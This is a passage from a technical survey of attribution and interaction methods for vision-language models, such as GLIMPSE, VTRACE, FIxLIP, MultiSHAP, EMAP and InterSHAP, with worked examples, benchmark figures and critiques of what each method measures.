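| Attention rollout | 5.7 | 96.5 | 10.8 |
| AttnLRP | 9.9 | 52.4 | 16.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| TAM | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |

Rollout does well on function words only because it highlights very little for any word. On this dataset, TAM improved the combined scores of seven models by 5.5 to 11.0 points.

These are tests of plausibility. Li and colleagues argue that tests of faithfulness don't suit generative models, because changing the picture also changes the text the model writes. But a tester can hold the original text fixed and measure how its probability changes as the picture is altered, as *Tracing the Evidence* does. AttnLRP, which did poorly against the outlines, had the second-best image-only insertion score in that paper's test on MMStar, a set of visual questions (0.563, compared with 0.539 for rollout). *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi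 and Cordy, 2026) compares both methods with TAM and others in a benchmark that a later section covers.

TAM's design also gives a reason to doubt that its maps measure contributions. In a standard generative model, later positions draw on the image vectors in the intermediate layers, but nothing uses the final vectors at the image positions, so changing only those final vectors would not change the answer. When the image comes before the question, the image vectors can't contain anything from the question, so the raw map for "fork" is the same whatever the user asks. The subtraction does depend on the text, but it could remove a real influence if the plate in the image made the model more likely to write "fork". TAM's maps are therefore better evidence of where the model represents a fork than of why it wrote the word.

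### LLaVA-CAM: gradients in the middle layers

Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *From Redundancy to Relevance*, introduced LLaVA-CAM, which adapts Grad-CAM to generative models. *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis* (2025) sets out an extended version. It computes the gradient of the answer's score with respect to every channel (one entry of the vector) at every position in a layer. Averaging over the positions gives each channel k a weight αₖ. The score of an image token i with vector Fᵢ is then

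max(0, α₁Fᵢ₁ + α₂Fᵢ₂ + …)

and the final map averages this over several middle layers. Applied to the final layer, Grad-CAM uses the word's output weights in place of α, which is TAM's raw map without the subtraction or the filter. In the middle layers, the image vectors do feed into the answer, so the gradients have a clearer link to it. The averaging weakens this link, because a token can score highly on a channel that affected the answer only through other positions.

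Zhang and colleagues used LLaVA-CAM to compare layers. They found a consistent pattern in where the flow of information converges, but the layer at which it drops sharply depended on the context.

### GLIMPSE: one map for a whole response

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) produces a single image map for a whole response. For each generated token, it computes gradient-weighted attention much as Chefer and colleagues do, but gives some heads and layers more weight than others. It then averages the tokens' image maps, using weights that depend on the probability the model gave each token and on how strongly the token relates to the prompt.

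Shen tested the maps on Qwen2.5-VL 32B with questions for which people had marked the relevant parts of the picture. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring patches first. A lower deletion score is better because it means the model's confidence falls faster. The table gives deletion and insertion scores over the first 30% of patches.

| Map | Rank correlation with human maps | Deletion | Insertion |
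|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Chefer et al., all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer et al., last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

Chefer and colleagues' method worked well on LXMERT but failed when applied to all the layers of this much deeper model. Shen attributes the failure to noise that builds up from the early layers. GLIMPSE traces relevance through every layer, but its depth factor grows by about 22% per layer. In a 64-layer model, the last 20 layers account for 98% of the factor's total, so the early layers contribute little unless their gradients are far larger. The correlation fell from 0.250 to −0.167 when Shen removed the depth factor, but only to 0.237 when Shen used just the last 20 layers.

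Human maps did better than GLIMPSE on both deletion and insertion, so on average people's marks were a better guide to the patches that mattered to the model. But the marks can still be wrong in a particular case. For example, the model correctly answered "clay" when asked what type of court a photograph showed. GLIMPSE highlighted the surface and the lines, while people had looked at the player.

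Xing and colleagues had reported a correlation of −0.20 on the same collection of human maps. Shen argues that Xing's method, which looks for a small sufficient area, made the models seem less like people than they are. The two studies used different models and possibly different questions, so Shen's explanation remains uncertain.

Weighting by probability makes the combined map play down words to which the model gave a low probability, which may be the words a user most needs to check. In a description of several dishes, for example, the model mentioned noodles that weren't there. The map for "noodles" highlighted an area without noodles, but it had little weight in the combined map because the word's probability was low.

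Shen and Li also disagree about function words. Li and colleagues count any highlighting for "is" as an error, whereas Shen finds that function words often have clean and meaningful maps. The choice between "is" and "are" can depend on how many objects the picture shows, so an empty map isn't always correct.

### VTRACE: influence through intermediate words

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a patch may influence an early word, which then influences the answer. VTRACE adds up these chains of influence. It first fills a table W with a direct score for each pair of earlier and later tokens. The score is high if the later token attends strongly to the earlier one and what it receives points in the same direction as the total change that attention makes to its vector. Before this comparison, VTRACE subtracts the average for the earlier token's modality, so that a patch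 is scored only on what distinguishes it from other patches.

After scaling W so that its largest entry is one, VTRACE sums over chains of every length:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

γ sets how much longer chains count. The sum ends after a finite number of terms, because each token can influence only later ones. Suppose the direct score from a patch to the answer is 0.1, the score from the patch to the word "wearing" is 0.5, and the score from "wearing" to the answer is 0.6. With γ = 1, the patch's total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

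In one example, the evidence was an officer's cap, which ranked 164th among 176 patches by direct score. Following only the strongest chain raised it to 51st, and adding up all chains raised it to 2nd.

On six sets of visual reasoning problems with Qwen3-VL 8B, VTRACE had better insertion and deletion scores than all seven comparison methods, including rollout and AttnLRP. When images and text were ranked together, its average insertion score was 0.610. The score fell to 0.470 without the chains but only to 0.602 without the rescaling between image and text described earlier, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the chains. Scoring every generated token took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for a single part of the response.

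The tests hold the response fixed, so they can detect influence that passes through the internal vectors at the reasoning words, but not whether removing a patch would have led the model to write different words and reach another answer.

Because W averages over all layers, it can create chains that no information could have followed. If a patch feeds into a word of the question only in layer 30, and the answer draws on that word only in layer 5, nothing passes from the patch to the answer through that word, but VTRACE still counts the chain.

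*MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses attention from eight selected heads, rather than tracing relevance through the layers, to cite the passage or image in a long document that supports an answer. To select the heads, the method replaces the evidence in 90 labelled examples with other content and picks the eight whose attention to that place falls most. It then scores whole images and stretches of text by these heads' average attention, so it can cite an image but doesn't locate anything inside it. With Qwen3-VL, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false citations, was above 0.58 for text, images and combinations of the two.

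### Input words and generated words

In one of GLIMPSE's examples, the model is asked "What type of condiment is on the top shelf second from the right?" and answers that the condiment is a jar of mustard. A map for "condiment" means something different in the question than in the answer. For the word in the question, the map can show which part of the picture the model matched with it, which is cross-modal relevance in the survey's sense. For the word in the answer, the map shows what led the model to write it, and the main reason may be that the question had just used it.

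A map for one generated word therefore belongs with the contributions, even when several such maps are stacked into what looks like a word-by-region table. The rows also depend on one another, because "jar" was already part of the model's input when it generated "mustard". A patch that influenced "mustard" only by leading the model to generate "jar" may score low in a map of direct influence and high in VTRACE.

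Some of these methods also compute scores for pairs of inputs along the way. In Chefer and colleagues' method, these scores are in the rows of R_ti for the question's words, and VTRACE's table has entries from patches to words in the prompt. TAM makes a map for each prompt word but uses only the word's output weights, so "right" gets the same raw map whether it means a direction or "correct". In a generative model that reads the image first, traced scores can run only from patches to words, because the patches come before the question and can't receive information from it.

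## How is the joint effect of a word and an image region measured?

A traced score can show that information passed from a patch to a word, but not whether the answer needed both of them. Hiding the two units separately and together does show this, and it takes four runs of the model. One run includes both units, one only the word, one only the region, and one neither. If v is the model's score for the answer, the *interaction* of the word and the region is

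v(both) − v(word) − v(region) + v(neither)

The formula compares the actual score with the score expected if the word and the region had independent effects. The word alone changes the score by v(word) − v(neither), and the region alone changes it by v(region) − v(neither). Adding both changes to v(neither) gives the expected score with both visible. The interaction is v(both) minus this expected score.

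### Three models with the same contributions

Suppose three models receive the question "what is she eating?" and the photograph of the woman with the donut. For simplicity, the only units are the word "eating" and the donut region. All three models give the answer "donut" a score of 0 when both units are hidden and 0.8 when both are visible.

| Model | Word alone | Region alone | Both | Shapley value of each unit | Interaction |
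|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two effects | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Needs both units | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Needs only one unit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

The model that needs only one unit behaves like the one with two donuts in the earlier masking example, so each unit again has a Shapley value of 0.4. In the model that needs both, a unit adds nothing if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is also 0.4.

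A heatmap of these contributions would therefore look the same for all three models, with "eating" and the donut equally bright. But blurring the donut lowers the score to 0.4 in the first model and to 0 in the second, and leaves it at 0.8 in the third. The interaction between the word and the region distinguishes these three cases. This matters to a user worried that a model relies on language habits, because the third model would answer "donut" without any picture.

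### What the sign means

*A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) describes two units as complementary if their interaction is positive and redundant if it is negative. Equivalently, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that the interaction is positive if one unit's presence increases the effect of adding the other, and negative if it decreases that effect.

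A negative value can also come from conflict between the two units rather than duplication. If "eating" and the donut each gave a score of 0.5 alone but only 0.2 together, the interaction would again be −0.8. The four separate scores distinguish conflict from duplication, but a heatmap of interactions doesn't show those scores.

A pair can have a positive interaction and still lower the answer's score. Suppose each unit alone lowers the score by 0.5, and both together also lower it by 0.5. The interaction is −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is positive because the second unit does not lower the score further once the first is present.

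The interaction also depends on the choice of score. Suppose the probability of "donut" is 0.1 when neither the word nor the region is visible, 0.3 when only one is, and 0.9 when both are. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. But each unit triples the probability whether or not the other is visible, so the interaction of the log-probabilities is zero. Anyone who claims that a model "combines" a word and a region therefore needs to state which score they used.

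### Averaging over the surrounding units

Real inputs have many more than two units, and the interaction of a pair depends on which others are visible. For units i and j and a set T of other visible units, the interaction is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

There are 2ⁿ⁻² possible sets T when the input has n units. The Shapley interaction index and the Banzhaf interaction index both average Δᵢⱼ(T) over all of them, but with different weights:

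Shapley: Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ(T)

Banzhaf: Σ [ 1 / 2ⁿ⁻² ] × Δᵢⱼ(T)

The Shapley index gives each size of T the same total weight, split equally among the sets of that size, while the Banzhaf index gives every set the same weight regardless of size.

Suppose a photograph shows three donuts, and the model scores 0.8 for "donut" when "eating" and at least one donut are visible, and 0 otherwise. The interaction between "eating" and the left donut is 0.8 when the other two donuts are hidden and 0 when either of them is visible. The Shapley index gives the case where both are hidden a weight of 1/3, so the result is 0.27. The Banzhaf index gives it 1/4, so the result is 0.20. Both values are well below 0.8 because the other donuts can replace the left one, even though the model can't answer without the word and at least one donut.

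The two indices diverge further as the number of units grows. With 12 units, the Shapley index gives the empty set a weight of 1/11 and the Banzhaf index gives it 1/1,024. The Banzhaf index puts about two thirds of its weight on sets with four to six of the ten surrounding units visible, compared with 27% for the Shapley index. The Shapley index therefore depends more on almost empty and almost complete inputs.

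Neither index divides up the model's output. Tsai and colleagues point out that the Shapley values of the single units already add up to the whole change in output, so the interactions are added on top of that total. In the model that needs both units, 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.6, which is twice the actual change. Tsai and colleagues instead look for scores for single units and pairs whose sums match v as closely as possible across all sets of visible units. This gives 0 for each unit and 0.8 for the pair in the model that needs both, and 0.8 for each unit and −0.8 for the pair in the model that needs only one. The scores for each model now add up to 0.8.

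### HBI: interactions as a training target

HBI, which Xue and colleagues list beside X-Pool under text-and-frame relevance, uses Banzhaf interactions to train a video search model. *Hierarchical Banzhaf Interaction for General Video-Language Representation Learning* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version and an extended one, HBI V2. The units are video frames and text tokens, with 12 frames and up to 32 tokens on MSR-VTT, the collection of captioned videos also used for X-Pool.

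The value v is the similarity between the text and the video. To compute it, the model compares every frame vector with every token vector, finds the highest similarity for each frame and each token, and takes a weighted average of these maxima. If a frame and a word correspond, including both should raise v by more than the sum of their separate effects.

With 44 units, each pair can appear with 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, combinations of the other units. Jin and colleagues therefore train a very small network to estimate the interactions from the table of similarities. During the main training, another small network predicts how strongly each frame and token are related, and an extra loss pulls these predictions towards the estimated interactions. The loss first applies a softmax to both the predictions and the estimates, over the tokens for each frame and over the frames for each token.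 The softmax keeps the differences between the candidates but discards their overall level, as with X-Pool's bars.

HBI repeats the procedure with larger units. It groups the 12 frames into 6 clips and then 2 longer segments, and the tokens into 16 phrases and then 4 larger groups. A phrase can then match a clip even when none of its words matches an individual frame.

Training with the interaction loss alone raised the share of texts for which the model ranked the right video first from 46.6% to 47.4%. Adding the interaction loss to a model that already used the larger units and a loss that keeps the levels consistent raised the share from 47.6% to 48.6%. HBI V2 reached 49.4% by also mixing some information from the whole text into the frame vectors, and from the whole video into the token vectors. One training step took 3.15 seconds with the complete method, compared with 2.06 seconds for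 the baseline. Searching the test set took only 1.1 seconds longer (19.2 seconds, compared with 18.1) because the model doesn't need the interactions after training.

The retrieval gains show that the interactions are a useful training signal, but they are weaker evidence about why the finished model matched a particular text and video. The small network that estimates the interactions receives only the table of similarities, so it can't measure how the encoders would respond if a frame were really missing. Each frame vector also contains information from other frames, because it has passed through four layers that mix them.

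Jin and colleagues illustrate the result with coloured lines between parts of a text and parts of a video. At the level of frames and tokens, most of the similarity goes to the end-of-text marker, which gives no information about individual words. The larger units are more informative. For instance, a group containing "driving" and "giving" matches the clip of a man driving, but it also contains "and", "a" and "of", so it isn't a phrase a person would have chosen.

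### Second-order attribution: dividing CLIP's similarity

CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately and then multiplies their vectors, so every part of the similarity depends on both inputs. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) use this structure to avoid masking thousands of pairs. They start with the four-term interaction but treat the whole image and the whole caption as the two units. To hide the image they replace it with a black one, and to hide the caption they replace it with padding tokens.

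Let g(a) be the vector of the image, h(b) the vector of the caption, and a₀ and b₀ the uninformative replacements. For a product of two vectors, the four terms simplify to

[g(a) − g(a₀)] · [h(b) − h(b₀)]

The method then divides each bracket among its units. It changes the black image into the real one in 50 small steps and computes gradients at each step. Multiplying the average gradient by the total change in a patch's representation gives a vector Gᵢ for that patch. These vectors add up to the first bracket, apart from a small error that shrinks with more steps. The same procedure gives a vector Hⱼ for each text token. The score for a patch and a token is Gᵢ · Hⱼ.

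Suppose a caption contains the words "woman" and "donut", and the image has two patches, one showing the head and the other the donut. The patch vectors are (0.4, −0.1) for the head and (0, 0.5) for the donut. The word vectors are (1, −0.2) for "woman" and (−0.2, 1) for "donut".

| | Head | Donut patch |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| "donut" | −0.18 | 0.50 |

The four scores add up to 0.64, which is also the dot product of the summed patch vectors (0.4, 0.4) and the summed word vectors (0.8, 0.8). The four scores therefore account for the whole joint effect of image and caption. This joint effect equals CLIP's similarity score only if the similarities involving the black image or the empty caption are close to zero.

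The method gives each word-patch pair a share of the interaction between the whole image and the whole caption, rather than measuring the effect of hiding that word and that patch. It doesn't score pairs of patches or pairs of words, so if two patches show the same donut, their redundancy affects the two patch vectors but has no score of its own.

To test the scores, Moeller and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring patch for an object word in a caption fell inside that object's box. For OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, a large set of captioned photographs, the patch fell inside the box in 79.0% of cases. Interaction-CAM, a simplified version with only one gradient step, reached 54.6%, and multiplying each patch vector with each word vector reached 38.1%. The percentage depends on the model as well as the method. For a CLIP model trained on LAION, another web collection, the same method reached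 63.3%, and further ordinary training on COCO, without boxes or region labels, raised this to 83.2%.

When a caption named two different objects in a photograph, the score between a word and the object it names was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. A mismatch between a word and an object thus often lowers CLIP's similarity score, even though CLIP's training only compares whole images with whole captions.

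Moeller and colleagues also replaced one object in each of 100 captions with a plausible wrong one. The overall similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the score between the object word and the original object's box. On a larger set of automatically written captions, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases and the box score in 74.1%. This test has an advantage over hiding patches because the changed captions are still normal sentences.

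About half of the clear failures came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. The model may connect the word "bat" with the whole field because the two rarely appear separately in its training data. Moeller and colleagues also acknowledge that they compute the scores at the second-to-last layer, where each patch already contains information from other patches. A high score at the bat's position may therefore partly reflect the player.

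### FIxLIP: fitting the similarity of masked inputs

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, return to masking. Their method, FIxLIP, explains CLIP and similar models such as SigLIP. It hides random sets of patches and tokens, records the similarity each time, and fits a formula with a constant, a term for every unit and a term for every pair:

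similarity ≈ e₀ + (sum of eᵢ over visible units) + (sum of eᵢⱼ over visible pairs)

The pairs can also be two patches or two words, so FIxLIP can directly represent the redundancy between two donut patches. Hidden patches become zeros, and the text encoder ignores hidden tokens.

Each unit stays visible with probability p. At p = 0.5, every set of visible units is equally likely, and the pair terms correspond to ordinary Banzhaf interactions. At p = 0.7, the masked inputs keep more of the original, so they look more natural. Fits made at 0.7 also did much better on heavily masked inputs than fits made at 0.3 on lightly masked ones.

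A FIxLIP explanation can still produce an ordinary heatmap, in which the value of unit i is eᵢ plus p times the sum of its pair terms. For the three models in the first example, p = 0.5 gives every unit a value of 0.4, so the heatmaps are again identical. At p = 0.7, the values are 0.4 for the model that adds the effects, 0.56 for the one that needs both units and 0.24 for the one that needs only one. The values differ because a unit's partner is now usually visible, which makes the unit matter more if the model needs both and less if either is enough. So p affects the meaning of the heatmap as well as the quality of the fit.

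The main obstacle is the number of pairs. A CLIP model with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens has 226 units and 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues reduce this number in one of two ways. They either estimate each unit's individual contribution first and keep the 72 strongest units, which leaves 2,556 pairs, or keep only the 196 × 30 = 5,880 pairs that combine a patch with a token. The first method could discard two units that have little effect on average but a strong effect together.

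They also save computation by masking the image and the text independently. Because CLIP encodes them separately, 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts require only 2,000 encoder runs, and combining them gives a million similarity scores. The experiments used about 2.1 million scores per explanation (2²¹). The version with Shapley interactions didn't use this shortcut, because nobody knows whether its weights can be separated by modality, so it used only about 131,000 scores (2¹⁷) in roughly the same time. The shortcut made the model's computation more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster, but the experiments still took about 16 days on a cluster with 16 A100 graphics processors. It requires separate encoders, so it doesn't work for fusion or generative models.

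One test combined four photographs into one picture and paired it with a text naming one to four of the objects in it. The score is the share of the total interaction that has the expected sign, which is positive between a word and the object it names and negative between a word and anything else. Random interaction values would score 0.25.

| Method | One object named | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
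| Chefer et al. | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Moeller et al. | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The methods in the first two rows give one score per unit. When the text names all four objects, these methods can highlight all four photographs but can't match each photograph to its word, so their scores approach 0.25. More accurate single scores would not remove this limit, because it comes from the format.

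With several objects, the method of Moeller and colleagues did best, perhaps because it computes only scores between text and image. FIxLIP was better at finding the sets of units that raise or lower the similarity most, which Baniecki and colleagues attribute to its terms for single units and for pairs within one modality. The alternatives reached a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with the similarities of randomly masked inputs, but FIxLIP has an advantage in that comparison because it fits those similarities directly. The method of Moeller and colleagues ran out of memory on the CLIP model with 196 patches when texts had more than 24 tokens.

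Single terms and pair terms can have opposite signs. For a picture of an elephant and a small white bird, the single term for the word "bird" was negative, so removing the word from the caption might raise the similarity. Yet the pair term for "bird" and the patch that contained the bird was positive. The model had evidently connected the word with the right place, but a list of contributions would show only that "bird" was unhelpful.

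### MultiSHAP: interactions in models that answer questions

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) applies the Shapley interaction index to every patch-token pair in models including ViLT, a fusion model that answers questions. It divides the image into 49 patches and hides patches and words in the same way as MM-SHAP. For question answering, v is the answer's logit (its score before the softmax), and for retrieval, v is the cosine similarity.

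MultiSHAP draws K random sets of visible units and, for each set, computes the four-term difference for every pair absent from it. The number of runs grows with K × patches × tokens, which is about 63,000 for K = 128 and a ten-token question. On a laptop with an Apple M2 Max chip, one explanation took 17.5 seconds with K = 32 and 70 seconds with K = 128, so 500 explanations with K = 128 took nearly ten hours. Like EAGLE, the method needs the answer's score but no gradients.

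The printed formula has an extra factor of 1/2, which halves every value but doesn't change their order or signs. The printed algorithm draws every set with equal probability, so it estimates the Banzhaf index. Wang and Wang also describe sampling sets by size, which would suit the Shapley index.

Wang and Wang summarise each table with a synergy ratio, the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of all absolute interactions. If the positive values add up to 6 and the negative ones to −4, the ratio is 0.6. They take a ratio above 0.5 as a sign that the model relies mainly on combining text and image. But the ratio leaves out the contributions of single units. A model could get almost its whole score from the question and still have a ratio of 1 if its only interactions were a few tiny positive ones.

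The mean ratios were close to 0.5. ViLT's was 0.515 on general questions, with 74.6% of its answers correct, and a medical model that identifies rare diseases from photographs of faces had 0.517, with 62.7% correct. Random errors in the estimates would also pull the ratio towards 0.5, since they are as likely to be positive as negative. The ratio varied more between diseases. It was 0.613 for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which has very distinctive facial features, 0.591 for Noonan syndrome and 0.543 for Angelman syndrome, whose features are less distinctive. This order makes sense medically, but three diseases are too few to establish a general relationship.

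Wang and Wang distinguish four patterns, according to whether positive or negative interactions dominate and whether they help or harm the answer. Their example of helpful negative interactions pairs a picture of a brown dog and a white dog with the question "Are both dogs white?" The model correctly answered "no", with a ratio of 0.408. The word "white" interacted negatively with the white dog, and Wang and Wang conclude that the model filtered out misleading evidence.

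A simpler explanation involves no filtering. The score is the logit for "no", so a negative interaction means that "white" and the white dog together lower that score by more than their separate effects would suggest. We would expect this if the model treated the white dog as evidence for "yes" and the brown dog outweighed it. The negative interaction would then work against the correct answer.

The example of harmful positive interactions is also ambiguous, because Wang and Wang's text and formula define v differently. Asked for the colour of the top of a bottle in a fridge, the model answered "orange" instead of "white". The question's words interacted positively with colourful objects lower in the fridge, and Wang and Wang attribute the mistake to these interactions. This follows if v is the score of the predicted answer, "orange", as their text describes it. But their formula defines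 v with the correct answer, "white", which would mean the same interactions favoured the right answer. An interaction map for a wrong answer is therefore hard to interpret unless it is labelled with the answer it explains. A later section covers independent tests of MultiSHAP.

### What a strong interaction leaves open

In one of FIxLIP's examples, the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" in the caption to an image patch showing the printed word "dollar". Baniecki and colleagues comment that the model could be right for the wrong reasons. The interaction shows that the similarity depended on having this word and this patch together, but not whether the model matched the first four letters, confused the meanings, or used the patch for something else that helped when the caption mentioned a doll.

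The same uncertainty applies even when the word and region seem related. Suppose "eating" and the donut have an interaction of 0.8. The model may have used the word to select the region near the woman's mouth and identified the food there. Or it may have learned that the answer to a question about eating is usually a food, and named the only food it detected anywhere in the picture. Both procedures need the word and the region, so both give 0.8. Moving the donut to a distant shelf and putting an apple in the woman's hand would distinguish them, because a model using the first procedure should switch to "apple", while one using the second might name either food.

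Pairwise scores can also hide a dependence on three units. Suppose the model answers "donut" with a score of 0.8 only when "eating", the woman's head and the donut are all visible. Each pair then has an interaction of 0 without the third unit and 0.8 with it, and with these three units, the Shapley and Banzhaf indices are both 0.4 for every pair. The table shows three moderate links, but not that the answer disappears when any one of the three units is missing. FIxLIP and MultiSHAP do not go beyond pairs because the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. For 226 units, there are 25,425 pairs but about 1.9 million groups of three.

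## How much of a prediction comes from combining image and text?

Pairwise scores spread the joint effect of "eating", the woman's head and the donut over three links. If the whole image and the whole text are the only two units, a single term captures every effect that depends on both. This term can't show which words or regions were involved, but it can show whether a model combined its two inputs or just added their separate effects.

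For an image v and a text t, the score of an answer can be split into three parts:

f(v, t) = g₁(v) + g₂(t) + g₁₂(v, t)

The first part depends only on the image, the second only on the text, and g₁₂ is what remains. If g₁₂ is always zero, the model is *additive*. It then works like two separate models, one for images and one for texts, whose scores are added.

The equation alone doesn't determine the parts, since g₁₂ could simply equal f, with the other two set to zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore require g₁₂ to average zero over all images for any fixed text, and over all texts for any fixed image. Only one g₁₂ meets these conditions:

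g₁₂(v, t) = f(v, t) − (average for t over all images) − (average for v over all texts) + (overall average)

This is the four-term interaction from the previous section, except that averages over other images and texts replace the hidden units.

### EMAP: pairing every text with every image

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, estimate these averages from a dataset using empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP). EMAP takes N matched text-image pairs and runs the model on all N² combinations of a text and an image. For each original pair, it adds the text's average score to the image's average score and subtracts the overall average. The result is g₁ + g₂, the model's score without the interaction. They prove that no other additive function has a lower squared error relative to the model's scores over the N² combinations.

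Suppose a dataset has only two image-question pairs. The model gives "donut" a score of 8 when the question about eating comes with the donut photograph, and 0 otherwise.

| Score for "donut" | Photo with a donut | Photo without one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what is she eating?" | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| "what colour is her hair?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 0 | 2 |

For the first pair, EMAP gives 4 + 4 − 2 = 6, so the interaction is only 8 − 6 = 2, even though the model needs both inputs. With hidden units as the comparison, the interaction would be the full 8. If the dataset had 100 questions and 100 photographs, and only this combination scored 8, the interaction would be 7.84. The size of the interaction therefore depends on the other examples in the dataset as well as on the model.

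Hessel and Lee use EMAP mainly to compare accuracy with and without the interaction between image and text. They first checked it on artificial data in which the label depends on the product of two vectors, one per modality. Two models that could learn this rule had accuracies of 99.6% and 99.0%, which fell to about chance (49.4% and 53.8%) after EMAP removed the interaction. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4% and 18.1%, so the separate effects of image and text also contributed to LXMERT's accuracy.

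The results were very different for seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. On six of them, removing the interaction changed the best model's result by 0.4 points or less. The exception was a task about how a tweet's text and picture relate, where the result fell from 53.4 to 51.0. In one sentiment task, a model that can combine text and image scored 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a linear model that can only add their separate contributions. The first model still scored 80.7% without the interaction, so almost all of its advantage must have come from handling each modality better.

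Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that a model is additive. In the donut example, the four scores without interaction are 6, 2, 2 and −2. If the best competing answer always scores 4, "donut" wins for the same combination of image and text as before, although the model needed both inputs to produce its original scores. Hessel and Lee point out that an additive function can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules that use one fact from the text and one from the image. The two exceptions are "exactly one of them is true" and its opposite. With three facts from each modality, they sampled more than five million random rules and found none that an additive function reproduced perfectly. Unchanged accuracy is therefore better evidence against complicated reasoning across modalities than against simple combinations.

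Like methods that mask pictures, EMAP gives the model unnatural inputs. Each text and image is natural on its own, but most of the N² combinations are not. A question about a dog's ears may be paired with a picture of an empty kitchen, and the model's score for that pair counts towards the averages. The number of runs also grows with the square of the number of pairs, so 500 pairs require 250,000 runs. For large datasets, Hessel and Lee suggest repeating the procedure on random samples of about 500 pairs.

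### InterSHAP: a percentage for the whole model

EMAP's accuracy comparison requires known correct answers, and it misses interactions that change the model's scores but not its accuracy. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) introduces InterSHAP, a score that directly measures the effect of interactions on the output. InterSHAP applies the Shapley interaction index to whole modalities, whereas MultiSHAP applies it to single patches and words. To hide a modality, InterSHAP replaces it with the same modality from other training examples and averages the resulting outputs.

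Suppose the probability of the predicted answer is 0.1 with both modalities hidden, 0.3 with only the image, 0.4 with only the text and 0.9 with both. The image's separate effect is 0.2, the text's is 0.3, and the interaction is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. The three values add up to the total change of 0.8. For a dataset, InterSHAP averages each value over all inputs and then computes

InterSHAP = |average interaction| / (|average image effect| + |average text effect| + |average interaction|)

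If every input were like this one, the score would be 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%.

InterSHAP averages interactions across inputs before taking the absolute value, so opposite interactions cancel. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this order to avoid inflating the score. But if the interaction were 0.3 for half the inputs and −0.3 for the other half, InterSHAP would be 0%, even though the model combined its modalities for every input. A local version computes the percentage for each input before averaging and would give 37.5% here. It is noisier, and Wenderoth and colleagues recommend it only for studying individual inputs.

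InterSHAP was tested on artificial data in which the label is "yes" if exactly one of two hidden facts is true. No additive function can reproduce this rule. A trained network scored 98.0% when each modality contained one fact and 0.2% when both facts were in the same modality. A network trained on meaningless data scored 57.8%, although it did no better than guessing. For that network, EMAP measured almost no effect on performance from combining the inputs (0.6 points). A high InterSHAP score therefore shows that a model combines its inputs, but not that doing so improves its performance.

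*Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a training objective meant to encourage synergy and reports that InterSHAP rose from 5.78% to 7.32% on a humour-detection dataset and from 1.34% to 2.54% on hospital records. The objective evidently changed the models, but the increases alone don't show that the new interactions were useful. *MSCR* (2026) reports similar increases for audio and video. It also checks how often the full model is right when the single-modality predictors are wrong, which is closer to a test of usefulness.

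A single percentage can also hide important exceptions. Wenderoth and colleagues trained networks to identify blood-forming cells from RNA and protein measurements, and the highest InterSHAP score was only 1.9%. But predictions for two rare cell types, which made up 6.5% of the data, depended largely on interactions.

EMAP and InterSHAP do not separate redundancy from synergy, because redundancy and synergy both make the joint effect differ from the sum of the separate effects. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates them by dividing the information about a model's answer into what only one modality provides, what either could provide, and what only the combination provides. Fang, Zhang and colleagues applied this mainly to generative models that take video, sound and text.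 Even when questions about music videos were designed to need both sight and sound, most of the information came from one modality alone, more often the video.

### DIME: four explanations for one answer

EMAP and InterSHAP don't show which parts of the input were involved. DIME, by Lyu and colleagues, splits the prediction the same way EMAP does, then explains each component with LIME, an older method.

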